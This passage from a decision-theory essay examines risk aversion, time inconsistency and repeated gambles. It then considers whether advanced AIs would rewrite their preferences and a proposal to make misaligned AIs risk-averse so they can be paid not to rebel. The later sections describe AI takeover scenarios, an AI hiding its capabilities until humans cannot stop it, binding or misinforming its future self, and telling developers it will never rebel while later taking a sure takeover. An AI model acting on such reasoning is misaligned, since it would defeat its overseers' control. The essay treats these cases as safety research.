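On this view an agent is a series of selves, each of which can influence later ones only as it might influence other people. Buchak compares them to two players in a game who each do the best they can given what the other will do, and end up with a result that both like less than another possible one. The result is unfortunate, but most game theorists would not call either player irrational. The agent with static CVaR was in this position when it took a sure $1 although all its selves preferred another plan.

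The agent can instead be seen as a single thing that lasts through time and chooses whole courses of action. Such an agent should be resolute, and it gets the 485. Buchak leaves open which picture is right, though she thinks resolve may be the better option if the selves of one person have a unity that separate people lack. She claims that critics can't combine the two pictures by treating later choices as fixed when the agent deliberates and as free when they judge the outcome. She accepts that anyone who holds both that sophisticated choice is correct and that ending up with a dominated strategy is irrational must reject her theory.

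This answers the charge that some particular choice was irrational. It is a weaker answer to Gustafsson, who grants that each self may choose well but criticizes the preferences that set the selves against each other. Buchak replies that preferences can make resolve or sophistication necessary without being irrational. The comparison with a game supports this reply less than it supports her defense of the choices, because two players usually want different things for themselves, whereas the selves in the common-ratio tree care about the same person's money and still disagree about how to get it.

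Another critic, Richard Pettigrew, gives an argument that doesn't depend on time: Buchak's agent values gambles inaccurately. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. With r(p) = p², Buchak's agent values each bet at 25, while an expected-utility maximiser values each at 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing. The squared errors add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250 for Buchak's agent and 50² + 50² = 5,000 for the expected-utility maximiser, whose values are therefore more accurate in either case. Buchak answers that the value of a gamble is a guide to choice and need not be an estimate of what the gamble will pay. An agent that cares more about bad results has no reason to count all errors equally. This answer seems sound, but it means giving up the natural idea that a gamble's value is a best guess at what it will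 be worth.

Briggs raises the more practical difficulty that Buchak's agent can't generally simplify a large decision by solving its parts separately, as Bellman's method does. A resolute agent has to consider the whole decision tree to find its best plan, and it is unclear how much of its life that tree should include. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that if rational agents are guided by their attitudes to long courses of action, Buchak's theory recommends approximately what expected utility theory does.

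## Whether repeated gambles wear risk aversion away

An agent's preferences about risk can also conflict without any time passing. It may refuse a gamble offered once but accept a hundred of them as a package, so its choice about each gamble conflicts with the policy it would choose for all of them. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets.

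A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average. The colleague loses money overall only if he wins fewer than 34 of them, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. But if the bets arrive one at a time and he refuses each, he never gets the package of 100 he wanted.

Samuelson thought the colleague had made a mistake. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the bet at every level of wealth it could reach along the way. Then whatever happens in the first 99 bets, it would rather skip the last one. The same reasoning applies to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first, so it would rather take none. Being almost sure to come out ahead does not justify accepting, because the unlikely losses could be very large. Samuelson also rejected the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave one better off, since it would favour a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars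 and a 49% chance of losing a million.

In Samuelson's view, the colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurer that covers twice as many ships can lose twice as much, and each owner is safer only if more owners share the losses. To divide the risk, the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1.

Some philosophers read the theorem as a proof that even moderate risk aversion is irrational. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson (2018) presents what he considers the strongest argument of this kind. He finds that it depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should doubt.

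### One bet and a hundred

The effect of repetition depends on the objective. In the calculations below, the tosses are independent and the agent must take all the bets or none.

With CARA and α = 0.01, the average of e^(−αX) for one bet is (e^(−2) + e^1)/2 = 1.427. Expected utility is 1 minus this average, or −0.427, so the agent refuses the bet. For independent bets these averages multiply, so the expected utility of n bets is 1 − 1.427ⁿ, which is negative for every n. Each bet is worth −$35.54 to the agent, however many it takes. The same agent would accept Samuelson's hundred small bets, which together have an expected value of $50 and are worth $48.88 to it.

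An agent that subtracts 0.01 times the variance from the mean also refuses any number of these bets. One bet has a mean of 50 and a variance of 150² = 22,500, so it scores 50 − 225 = −175. The means and variances of independent bets add, so a hundred bets score −17,500. That is lower than the score for a certain loss of $10,000, the worst possible result of the hundred bets, because this objective doesn't respect dominance.

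Under CVaR, by contrast, the agent refuses any package of up to 17 bets and accepts any larger one. The worst 20% of outcomes from one bet are all losses, so a single bet scores −100. With a hundred bets, the mean grows a hundredfold to $5,000, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold, from $150 to $1,500. The worst 20% of outcomes then average about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the package scores about $2,900.

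Buchak's theory can produce the same switch. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, one bet is worth −$25 and two are worth −$12.50, but three are worth $9.38.

| Objective | One bet | A hundred bets |
|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.01 (certainty equivalent) | −36 | −3,554 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | −175 | −17,500 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −100 | about 2,900 |
| Buchak's theory, r(p) = p² | −25 | about 4,150 |

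### When risk aversion falls with wealth

Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which an agent's aversion to a gamble of fixed size is inversely proportional to its wealth. For example, the utility functions √w and −1/w have relative risk aversion of 1/2 and 2. Samuelson's theorem may not apply to a CRRA agent, because the agent might refuse the bet now but take it once it was richer. Samuelson warned about this in a footnote.

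Suppose an agent with utility √w starts with nothing and can have either $40 for sure or a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing. For a single choice, the sure sum gives √40 = 6.32 and the toss gives √100/2 = 5.00, so the agent takes the $40. If it must make the same choice three times over, the sure sums give √120 = 10.95. Three tosses give

(3·√100 + 3·√200 + √300)/8 = 11.22

so the agent now prefers to toss. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values each toss at $37.99 and takes the $40 every time.

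CRRA does not justify the choices of Samuelson's colleague, though, because his alternative was to do nothing. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, calculated how much wealth an agent needs before it accepts a binding package of Samuelson's bets. With relative risk aversion of 2, it needs $401 for one bet, $435 for two and $1,103 for eleven. A larger package could leave a poor agent with almost nothing, so an agent that refuses one bet also refuses the packages. With $10,001, just enough to cover a hundred losses, an agent with relative risk aversion between about 8.5 and 48 takes one bet but refuses a hundred. An agent with that wealth refuses the single bet only if its relative risk aversion is above 48, far higher than empirical estimates. Whelan therefore finds the colleague's refusal of one bet harder to explain than his acceptance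 of a hundred.

A risk-averse agent may accept repeated bets if it is free to stop, even if it would refuse a single bet or a commitment to two. For an agent with $390 and utility −1/w, where w is its wealth, one bet is as good as having $389 for sure and committing to two is as good as having $377, so it refuses both offers. If it can see the first result and bet again only after a win, the offer is as good as having $392 for sure, so it accepts. Whelan cites a 1996 proof by Christian Gollier that agents whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth can accept bets in a sequence like this that they would refuse as single bets.

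Other expected-utility maximisers do make the colleague's choice. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets while refusing any one of them alone is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". The main condition, as Zhao states it in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, is that utility must not fall exponentially with losses, meaning that u(x)·e^(ax) goes to zero for every positive a as losses grow without limit. For example, an agent might count each dollar below its starting wealth as 2.5 and each dollar above it as 1. One bet then scores (200 − 250)/2 = −25, but two score 400/4 + 100/2 − 500/4 = +25. This fits the colleague's explanation that losses hurt him more than gains pleased him.

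CARA does not meet the condition. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2023), proposes a broader condition: agents eventually prefer the option with the higher expected value if their absolute risk aversion steadily rises or steadily falls with wealth. This is too broad, because an agent with u(w) = −e^(−0.01w) − e^(−0.02w) meets it and still refuses any number of Samuelson's bets. The agent's absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, but each further bet lowers the expected value of both terms.

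### Stability under repetition and stability over time

An agent is stable under repetition if it gives the same verdict on one bet as on any number of independent copies of it. This is a different property from time consistency, and an objective can have either one without the other:

| | Time-consistent | Time-inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on one bet and on many | The mean, CARA | Mean-variance |
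| Verdict can change with the number | Square-root utility, the utility with a kink | CVaR, Buchak's theory |

A mean-variance agent makes the same decision about any number of bets offered as a package, although it reversed its own plan in the coin tree. Samuelson's bet can show both behaviors. Suppose the agent multiplies the variance by 0.002. Each bet adds 50 − 45 = 5 to the score, so two bets score 10 and the agent accepts any number. Now suppose it sees the first toss before deciding on the second. Its best plan is to bet again only after a loss, which scores 21.25. But after a win, it scores the second bet at 5 and takes it. An agent that must accept or refuse the whole package can't reverse its plan, because it makes no choice midway.

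The square-root agent, by contrast, obeys independence and so never abandons a plan, but whether it accepts the coin toss depends on how many tosses are still to come. An earlier theorem identified CARA as the form that combines time consistency with indifference to timing, and CARA also passes the repetition test.

### The argument from the long run

Several philosophers have used repeated gambles to argue against risk aversion in general. Zhao imagines an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving all of them or none. Many people would choose to save the 400. But if officials face a hundred independent choices like this, gambling every time saves 50,000 people on average instead of 40,000, and has only about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than the safe policy. Zhao argues that anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse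 would prefer always gambling. The choices need not be identical, as long as no single one has much higher stakes than all the rest.

Zhao then argues that each choice should follow the policy the agent prefers for the whole series. This is resolute choice when one person makes all the choices, and a form of rule consequentialism when many people make them. Under that form, each person should follow the rule that would give the best prospect if everyone followed it.

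Whether an agent has to judge its choices this way depends on its objective. An agent that maximises expected utility must take known future offers into account because they affect how much it will have in the end, so ignoring them would be a mistake by its own standard. Suppose the square-root agent will choose twice between $40 and the toss. Its best plan is to toss first, then take the $40 if it lost and toss again if it won. This scores 9.20, against 8.94 for taking the $40 twice. The agent would refuse the toss if it were offered the choice only once, but it needs no resolve to follow this plan, because it will still prefer the plan when it makes the second choice.

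The CVaR agent's selves do not agree in this way. If a hundred of Samuelson's bets arrive one at a time, the last self will refuse whatever has happened before, because a single bet scores −100. The self before it foresees this refusal, so it also faces a single bet and refuses, and so on back to the first. A consistent planner takes no bets and scores 0, while a resolute agent takes them all and scores about 2,900. A naive agent that compares only taking all the remaining bets with taking none bets 83 times and then stops, which scores about 2,240 when evaluated at the start.

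Zhao considers it irrational to end up with a series of choices that is clearly worse than another the agent could easily have carried out. A defender of Buchak's view of the self would answer that no single self could have carried it out. This is the same dispute as the earlier one about resolve, and repeating the gamble gives the last self no independent reason to accept a bet it dislikes. Zhao replies that someone who ignores their long-term preferences hardly thinks of themselves as one person who exists over time. That may persuade someone who already sees their life this way, but it does not show that the last bet is good for the person who has to take it.

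Zhao also accepts the consequence that a young official with many decisions ahead should gamble in the epidemic, while an official about to retire may save the 400, even though both face the same choice with the same patients. Zhao suggests that people who find this hard to accept should doubt that risk aversion is permissible.

Thoma uses a version of the long-run argument against Buchak's theory, and she anticipates the reply that agents are free to choose how far ahead to look. She argues that if they are, the theory no longer describes a steady disposition towards risk. The CVaR agent illustrates this worry, because it accepts when it considers 18 bets and refuses when it considers 17.

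Wilkinson answers that even resolute agents keep much of their risk aversion. His example compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the sure cure until it faces more than 2,540 such choices. Someone who donated once a week would need almost 49 years to make that many. An agent with logarithmic utility needs at least 5,060 choices before it switches, or about 97 years of weekly donations. One can therefore justify mild caution over a lifetime of donations by assuming the donor is more risk-averse.

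There are also cases where repetition doesn't reduce risk aversion. If two options have the same mean, such as one certain cure and an even chance of two cures or none, an agent with a concave utility function prefers the certain one however often it chooses. A choice can also have stakes high enough to outweigh all later decisions, however many there are. Wilkinson mentions a leader deciding whether to start a war. He argues that a theory that differs from maximizing the mean only in such cases still matters, because mistakes in them do the most harm. For consistent planners, he also includes decisions near the end of life, when few gambles remain.

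These replies show that the long-run argument does not eliminate risk aversion, but it remains a strong argument against caution over small, frequent gambles. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) argue that business managers who act cautiously are often making an error that reflection can correct, and they recommend aiming for a more profitable portfolio of decisions as a whole. A firm whose managers each turn down a good but risky project gives up the whole portfolio, just as Samuelson's colleague gives up his hundred bets.

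### Many copies of one agent

In another version of the argument, many copies of an agent each make one choice. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes CARA as a training target for AI systems, cites a 2022 paper by Wilkinson for this version. Each copy may prefer that they all ignore risk rather than all play safe. They might then all ignore risk, either because they communicate and agree to do so or because each expects the others to reason as it does.

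This matters to a copy only if it cares about the combined result. If each of a hundred CVaR agents wants money only for itself, its own bet still scores −100 whatever the others do, so it should refuse. If they all care about the total, each copy's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If it expects the other 99 to accept, adding its own bet raises the CVaR of the total by about $40, so it accepts too. If it expects them to refuse, its bet would be the only one and would still score −100, so it refuses.

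The copies therefore have an easier problem than one agent's successive selves. The last self in a series knows how the earlier bets turned out, so those bets can no longer offset its own risk. Copies that choose at the same time can still offset each other's risks. Each copy needs only to be confident that the others will accept, and it can then accept without acting against its own preferences.

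With square-root utility, the copies may do better by choosing differently. Suppose three copies start with nothing, care about their total winnings, and can each take $40 or toss a coin for $100. Their expected utility is 10.95 if all three take the $40, 11.22 if all three toss, and 11.37 if two toss and one takes the $40. Reasoning alike would let identical copies improve on all taking the $40, but to reach the best result they would need some way to give one copy a different role.

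A CARA agent gains nothing from such an agreement when the bets are independent, because the other copies' bets don't affect its choices. Forethought notes that only CARA and risk-neutral agents make the same choices whatever independent gambles they have in the background. An agent with α = 0.001 values one of Samuelson's bets at $38.79 and a hundred independent ones at $3,879. But if a single toss settles all hundred, they amount to one bet that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, which the agent values at −$9,307. Copies that share a mistaken belief can be in this position, since they will all be wrong together. For the same reason, Zhao excludes from his argument uncertainty about which moral theory is true.

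## Whether an advanced AI would rewrite its risk-averse preferences

People can do little to change their attitude to risk, but a computer program might be able to edit its objective or write a successor with a different one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would instead protect their utility functions from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot. If someone tried to make the robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

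The robot judges the change by its current goal. An agent with time-inconsistent risk aversion can apply the same test and reach the opposite conclusion. Before the first toss in the coin tree, the mean-variance agent knows that if it keeps its formula, it will gamble after tails, which scores 0.40 under that formula. If it replaces the formula with the bound agent's utility function, 1.2x − 0.2x², it will take the dollar, which scores 0.45 under the original formula. It therefore has to replace the formula to get the result it currently prefers.

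This motive disappears once the coin lands. After tails, the agent prefers the gamble, so it would resist the rewrite for the same reason that the robot resists checkers.

### A discount function with a clock

Omohundro allowed that, in exceptional cases, a system would want to change its utility function. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a defeated military system might accept new goals to avoid destruction. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a more general motive. If other agents can observe an AI's goals, the AI might edit them to bargain better, make credible promises or resist blackmail.

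Miller and Yampolskiy had earlier applied this idea to a single agent. They argue that an AI with time-inconsistent preferences can regard its future selves as other agents, and may change its preferences to influence what those selves do. Their case concerns discounting, and risk plays no part in it. The AI divides the utility of whatever it will consume in t periods by 1 + t. They propose that it could switch to maximising

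Σ U(r_t) / (1 + t + m)

where r_t is what it consumes t periods from now and m is the number of periods since it rewrote itself. Take the agent from the first section, which on Monday preferred 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, then took the 16. If it rewrites itself on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. It then values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, the same values as on Monday, so it waits.

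The same motive applies to risk, since in both cases an agent can get a better result by its present standard if its later self uses a different one. But the repair is harder for the mean-variance agent. The discounting agent needs to track only the time, so it can adopt its new function without knowing what choices lie ahead, and the function will still give the right answer when an unexpected choice comes up. The mean-variance agent has to know its best plan first, because the number it builds into its new utility function depends on that plan's mean.

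A mistake about the future can therefore do lasting damage. Suppose the agent rewrites itself to maximise 1.2x − 0.2x², and then learns that it will receive an extra $20 however the coins land. Under the original objective, this is an improvement because it raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. But the new utility function peaks at $3, so the rewritten agent would throw most of the money away. A CVaR agent that fixed its threshold at $1 would keep the $20 but would make no effort to get it.

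### Binding or weakening the later self

Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an AI could constrain its future self instead of rewriting its preferences. It might reduce that self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information it receives. The weakened self would know what its predecessor wanted, share most of its preferences, and realise that the predecessor made better decisions, so it might follow the old plan for fear of making a serious mistake. Miller and Yampolskiy add that this approach is dangerous, because a less intelligent self may decide badly, and that it fails if the future self could face more situations than its predecessor could give instructions for.

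Withholding information works especially well against reversals caused by risk. The mean-variance agent keeps to its plan if it has to choose without seeing how the coin landed, so its later self could remain just as intelligent. Hiding the results of gambles would not help the discounting agent, because its preferences change as time passes.

They also give six reasons why an AI might not rewrite itself, or might put it off. Most of them apply to risk as well:

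| Reason | Does it carry over to risk? |
|---|---|
| The AI's creators have prevented it from changing its utility function | Yes |
| The AI dislikes changing itself, or could remove the conflict only by giving up one of its goals | Yes |
| It can bind its later self in some other way | Yes, and it can also withhold news |
| It waits until humans can no longer stop it, to avoid revealing what it can do | Yes, but news may arrive first and change which plan it wants to protect |
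| Rewriting takes time that it could spend acquiring resources | Yes, and the gain may be small, such as five cents in the coin tree |
| Clocks run at different speeds near a black hole or close to the speed of light, so it has no fixed measure of elapsed time | Not usually, since a fixed target needs no clock |

Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This argument is weak for both discounting and risk, because the fact that most possible formulas are inconsistent is little evidence of which ones a given process will produce. For instance, an AI trained on long tasks may lose reward whenever it abandons a good plan, which would favour consistent behaviour from the start.

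### Pressure towards expected utility

A broader argument applies to every agent that violates expected utility theory. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) summarises an early version. An AI consists of code, so it can modify itself more easily than a human can. Agents that don't maximise expected utility are open to money pumps, so such an AI has an incentive to modify itself until it is safe from them. We should therefore expect advanced AIs to behave like expected-utility maximisers.

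An AI's incentive to rewrite its risk-averse preferences depends on how often they make it worse off. An AI that will make only one decision has no reason to change them, while one that will make millions of related decisions may lose a little on many of them. An expected-utility maximiser has no such incentive, provided it trusts its later reasoning and nobody treats it differently because of its goals.

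Even if the argument is right, it doesn't determine which utility function the AI will end up with. In the coin tree, the mean-variance agent would adopt 1.2x − 0.2x². If heads paid $2 instead of nothing, the agent would plan to gamble, and the same method would give it 1.8x − 0.2x². If two copies of one AI each faced a different one of these trees and then rewrote themselves, they would have different goals. Offered a choice between $1 and a fair coin toss for $4 or nothing, the first copy would take the dollar and the second would choose the toss.

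### Possible end states

The agent can deal with its inconsistency in several ways. Suppose again that it can take 42 cents to stay out of the coin tree. The last column shows each outcome's score under the original mean-variance objective, as calculated before the first toss.

| What the agent becomes | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, with its formula unchanged | Enters and gambles | 0.40 |
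| A consistent planner | Takes the 42 cents | 0.42 |
| A maximiser of 1.2x − 0.2x² | Enters and takes the dollar | 0.45 |
| A resolute agent | Enters and takes the dollar | 0.45 |
| A CARA agent with α = 0.4 | Enters and gambles | 0.40 |
| A CARA agent with α = 0.63 | Enters and takes the dollar | 0.45 |
| A CARA agent with α = 1 | Takes the 42 cents | 0.42 |

Time consistency alone therefore gives the agent no reason to adopt a new objective. If it adopted CARA with α = 0.4, it would never reverse a plan, but by its present objective it would do no better than if it stayed naive. The agent would choose the new objective that scores best by its present one, and here three options tie for best.

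The three behave very differently outside this tree. The quadratic maximiser throws away money above $3, while the CARA agent always wants more. The resolute agent keeps its old formula but applies it to whole policies, judged from the start, so it can account for the unexpected $20. It copes best with surprises, but it has to remember what might have happened on branches it can no longer reach. An AI that foresaw only the coin tree would have no reason to prefer any of the three, so its later behaviour could depend on which was easiest to program.

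Of the table's responses to inconsistency, only consistent planning does not require the agent to rewrite its preferences or have the resolve to stick to its original plan. If rewriting cost more than three cents, consistent planning would be the best option.

### Choosing a successor

An AI might also build a successor, or help to train one, without changing its own code. This is a choice among policies, because the goals it gives the successor will determine a long series of later acts. An agent that is cautious about single acts may still prefer a bold policy.

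Suppose the agent that averages the worst 20% of outcomes can build a successor before a hundred of Samuelson's bets arrive one at a time. An exact copy would refuse every bet, as the agent itself would, and score zero. A successor that took every bet would score about 2,900, so by its own standard the agent should not build the copy.

It could do better still with a successor that has a fixed threshold, like the committed saver's. This successor would care only about the average while its winnings were well below the threshold, so it would take the bets. It would stop once it reached the threshold. Someone who had watched the original agent refuse every bet would expect the successor to be cautious too, but it wouldn't be until it had won a lot of money.

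A CARA agent that refuses one of these bets also refuses any number of independent copies of it, so it would not build a successor that takes every bet. The mean-variance agent wouldn't build that successor either, but it may still want one that differs from itself, as the coin tree shows.

### Does any theorem force the change?

Many writers on AI safety have claimed that mathematics settles this question. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than another available strategy in some respect and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the cited theorems shows that such agents are liable to follow dominated strategies.

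The best-known theorem is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It doesn't mention losses or dominated strategies. "Dutch book" theorems do mention sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim precisely and proves it false.

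Money pump arguments could fill the gap, but Thornley stresses that they rest on assumptions that may not be true of an AI. His main example is completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. That person's preferences are incomplete, because if they were indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg.

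An agent with such gaps could swap the egg for the album, then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this rule protects it from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences and never makes it act against a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own choices.

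This defence doesn't help the agents in the coin tree. Mean-variance and CVaR give every gamble a number, so their preferences have no gaps. The proof also assumes that the agent ranks its options the same way throughout. Suppose the mean-variance agent turns down the 42 cents and the coin lands tails. Thornley's rule forbids it to gamble, because gambling was worth less than the 42 cents when judged from the start. But the agent now prefers the gamble to the dollar, so the rule requires it to act against its current preference. To follow the rule, it would have to be resolute or rewrite itself. Thornley shows that no theorem implies an AI must maximise expected utility, but an agent with one of these objectives can still have a reason to change.

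### Whether the change is worth the trouble

Bales doubts that advanced AIs will make themselves immune to money pumps, because the benefits are smaller than they seem. Immunity is useful only against someone who knows the AI's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Such a person could often use fraud or force instead, which also work on expected-utility maximisers. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive fierce competition.

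Immunity also has drawbacks. The agent could put the effort into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. And an AI that designs an immune successor may have to give it goals that the AI doesn't share. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without this cycle must lack one of the three preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, even though the first AI prefers C.

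Time inconsistency weakens the first of these points, because it can harm an agent that never meets an exploiter. The mean-variance agent falls short of its own plan whenever it tosses the coin, gets tails and has a choice. Bales acknowledges in a footnote that external events can cause losses without an exploiter, but thinks they would justify only a limited immunity, which is likely to arise naturally. His last point about costs applies fully, since the rewritten mean-variance agent would give up money that the original wanted.

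He accepts a weaker claim, that AIs will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. This seems to be the most the argument can support. An AI that often makes plans under uncertainty would have a reason to become consistent about those plans, but little reason to remove an inconsistency that will probably never matter.

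How far an AI would go in rewriting its preferences depends on disputed facts about its foresight, its likely gains and losses, and its ability to modify itself. A naive agent expects to carry out its plan, so it sees no reason to change its preferences. Thornley notes that when an agent loses because it didn't know what was coming, its preferences need not be at fault. Rewriting gains the mean-variance agent only three to five cents per tree, and a badly chosen utility function could lose it far more. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI's creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function. Bales says it is unclear whether we should expect self-modification at all, so he focuses on the pressure that developers and competition put on AIs as people build them.

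### Training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion

These questions matter in practice because some researchers want to make AIs risk-averse on purpose. Forethought published one such proposal in June 2026, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) credits it to Thornley and William MacAskill. The aim is to guard against an AI that turns out misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such an AI were risk-averse enough about money and other resources, its developers could pay it not to rebel.

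Suppose an advanced AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it cared only about the average amount of resources it would control, it would prefer a guaranteed payment to rebelling only if the payment exceeded half the universe. Forethought recommends training AIs towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the amount of resources the AI controls. This utility never exceeds 1, however large w is. If a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5.

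The developers offer the AI a payment of x dollars for cooperating. It thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word and a 49% chance that it will get nothing. With α = 0.01, it prefers to cooperate if

0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds when x is more than 100·ln 51, or about $393. Forethought gives the figure as $394. If the AI discounts later payments at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

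The exact degree of risk aversion matters less than one might expect. With α = 0.000001, the AI is almost neutral about bets of $1,000, and the payment rises to $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be affordable for a very capable AI. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The scheme fails if the AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of payment. Forethought expects this to happen eventually with extremely powerful AIs, but hopes that less powerful ones can help align them first.

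An AI that could reason its way out of risk aversion would be of little use for this purpose. Forethought argues that CARA is "reflectively stable", meaning that an AI that examined its preferences would keep them. Agents with CARA maximise expected utility, so the usual money pumps and the arguments from repeated gambles or many copies don't work on them. Forethought accepts that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise, but sees nothing that would lead the AI to abandon the preference.

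Unlike constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's violate independence and so leave an agent open to money pumps. This vulnerability is a reason to expect a rank-dependent AI's preferences to be less stable, but if Thornley and Bales are right that an AI need not remove every such weakness, it does not prove that those preferences would change.

A simpler objection is that weighting probabilities doesn't make an AI willing to cooperate for a small payment. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, cooperating for a payment x is worth 0.51²·x, and rebelling is worth 0.5² times the value of controlling the universe. The payment would have to exceed 96% of that value.

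A bounded utility function would bring the price down, but the violation of independence would remain.

An AI with mean-variance preferences would accept a small payment not to rebel, since rebellion has an enormous variance, but its plans would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Suppose the AI might later get a chance at a takeover that couldn't fail. Like the agent that can take $1 or $20 after tails, it would plan to turn the chance down, then take it once it came. If it didn't foresee this change, it could honestly tell its developers that it would never rebel.

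### Whether CARA would last

A CARA agent never reverses its plan in the coin tree, so it would gain nothing there by restricting its later choices. Omohundro's argument therefore applies to it as it does to the chess robot. This removes one motive for the agent to rewrite its preferences, but others remain.

One source of time inconsistency is the way Forethought measures wealth, as the AI's net worth plus the present value of its future payments. Suppose the AI discounts at 10% a year and recalculates its wealth each year in that year's money, but always uses α = 0.01. In five years it will choose between $75 for sure and an even chance of $300 or nothing. In today's money, the $75 is worth $46.57 and the gamble is worth $54.88, so the AI plans to gamble. When the time comes, the gamble is worth only $64.46 in that year's money, so it takes the $75. It reverses its plan even though its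 discounting is exponential and its α never changes, because its risk aversion towards a year-five dollar has in effect risen from 0.0062 to 0.01.

The AI could prevent this with a rewrite much like Miller and Yampolskiy's, by adopting the utility function

1 − e^(−αw/1.1^m)

where m is the number of years since the rewrite. But its aversion to risking a current dollar would then fall every year. The payment needed to stop it rebelling would grow by 10% a year, to $633 after five years and about $46,000 after fifty. Forethought avoids the reversal in its formula for paying AIs during training, because it measures all wealth from a fixed starting date. That date is the start of a training episode, though, so an AI at work in the world might not know which date to use.

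The AI's other goals could give it another motive. Forethought doesn't assume that the AI values money for its own sake. Suppose it wants paperclips, has CARA with α = 0.01 per paperclip, and can make one paperclip per dollar. If the price rises to $100 per paperclip, its attitude to money changes even though its final goal doesn't. Its α per dollar falls to 0.0001, and the necessary payment rises to about $39,300.

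Stability also depends on what training changed. Forethought argues that if an AI wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and money buys them at a constant rate, then it can be risk-averse about money only if it is irrational or wrong about what money can buy. Training on other tasks would penalize both faults, so Forethought conjectures that the AI would come to value paperclips differently instead. If the AI has instead learned only a habit of choosing cautiously, it might drop the habit on reflection, because caution would get it fewer paperclips on average.

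Threats could give even a perfect expected-utility maximiser a motive to rewrite its preferences. A CARA agent's utility is bounded above but not below. Forethought describes an AI with α = 0.01 that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones, so anyone who could credibly threaten to make red paperclips would have great power over it. Miller and Yampolskiy, following Omohundro, expect an AI in this situation to gain by visibly changing its utility function so that it dislikes giving in to blackmail. Forethought argues that AIs would trust their developers' offers more than an outsider's, but that argument addresses bribes better than threats.

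Finally, no real AI would follow the CARA formula exactly. Forethought replies that this results from limited computing power, which an AI can't fix by revising its preferences. That is right for errors of calculation, but training could also produce an AI whose α varies with how someone describes a choice, or with the size of the stakes in a way that no single utility function can match. The AI could fix that by settling on one value of α, and it would favour whichever value it had when it did the rewriting.

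Such a rewrite might be harmless, since payments could work across a wide range of α. It would be dangerous if the AI were close to risk-neutral when it considered a takeover and made that attitude permanent. Forethought suggests training AIs on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000, but acknowledges that these gambles are very different from a real chance to take over the world.

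## What trained AI systems do with risk over time

Developers can make an AI cautious by writing a risk measure into its objective, or by training it on examples and descriptions of cautious behaviour. The first approach suits reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Developers usually want the highest average total reward. To add caution, they can apply a risk measure either to the total reward of a whole run, which gives a static objective, or afresh at every step, which gives a nested one.

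### One screen, two histories

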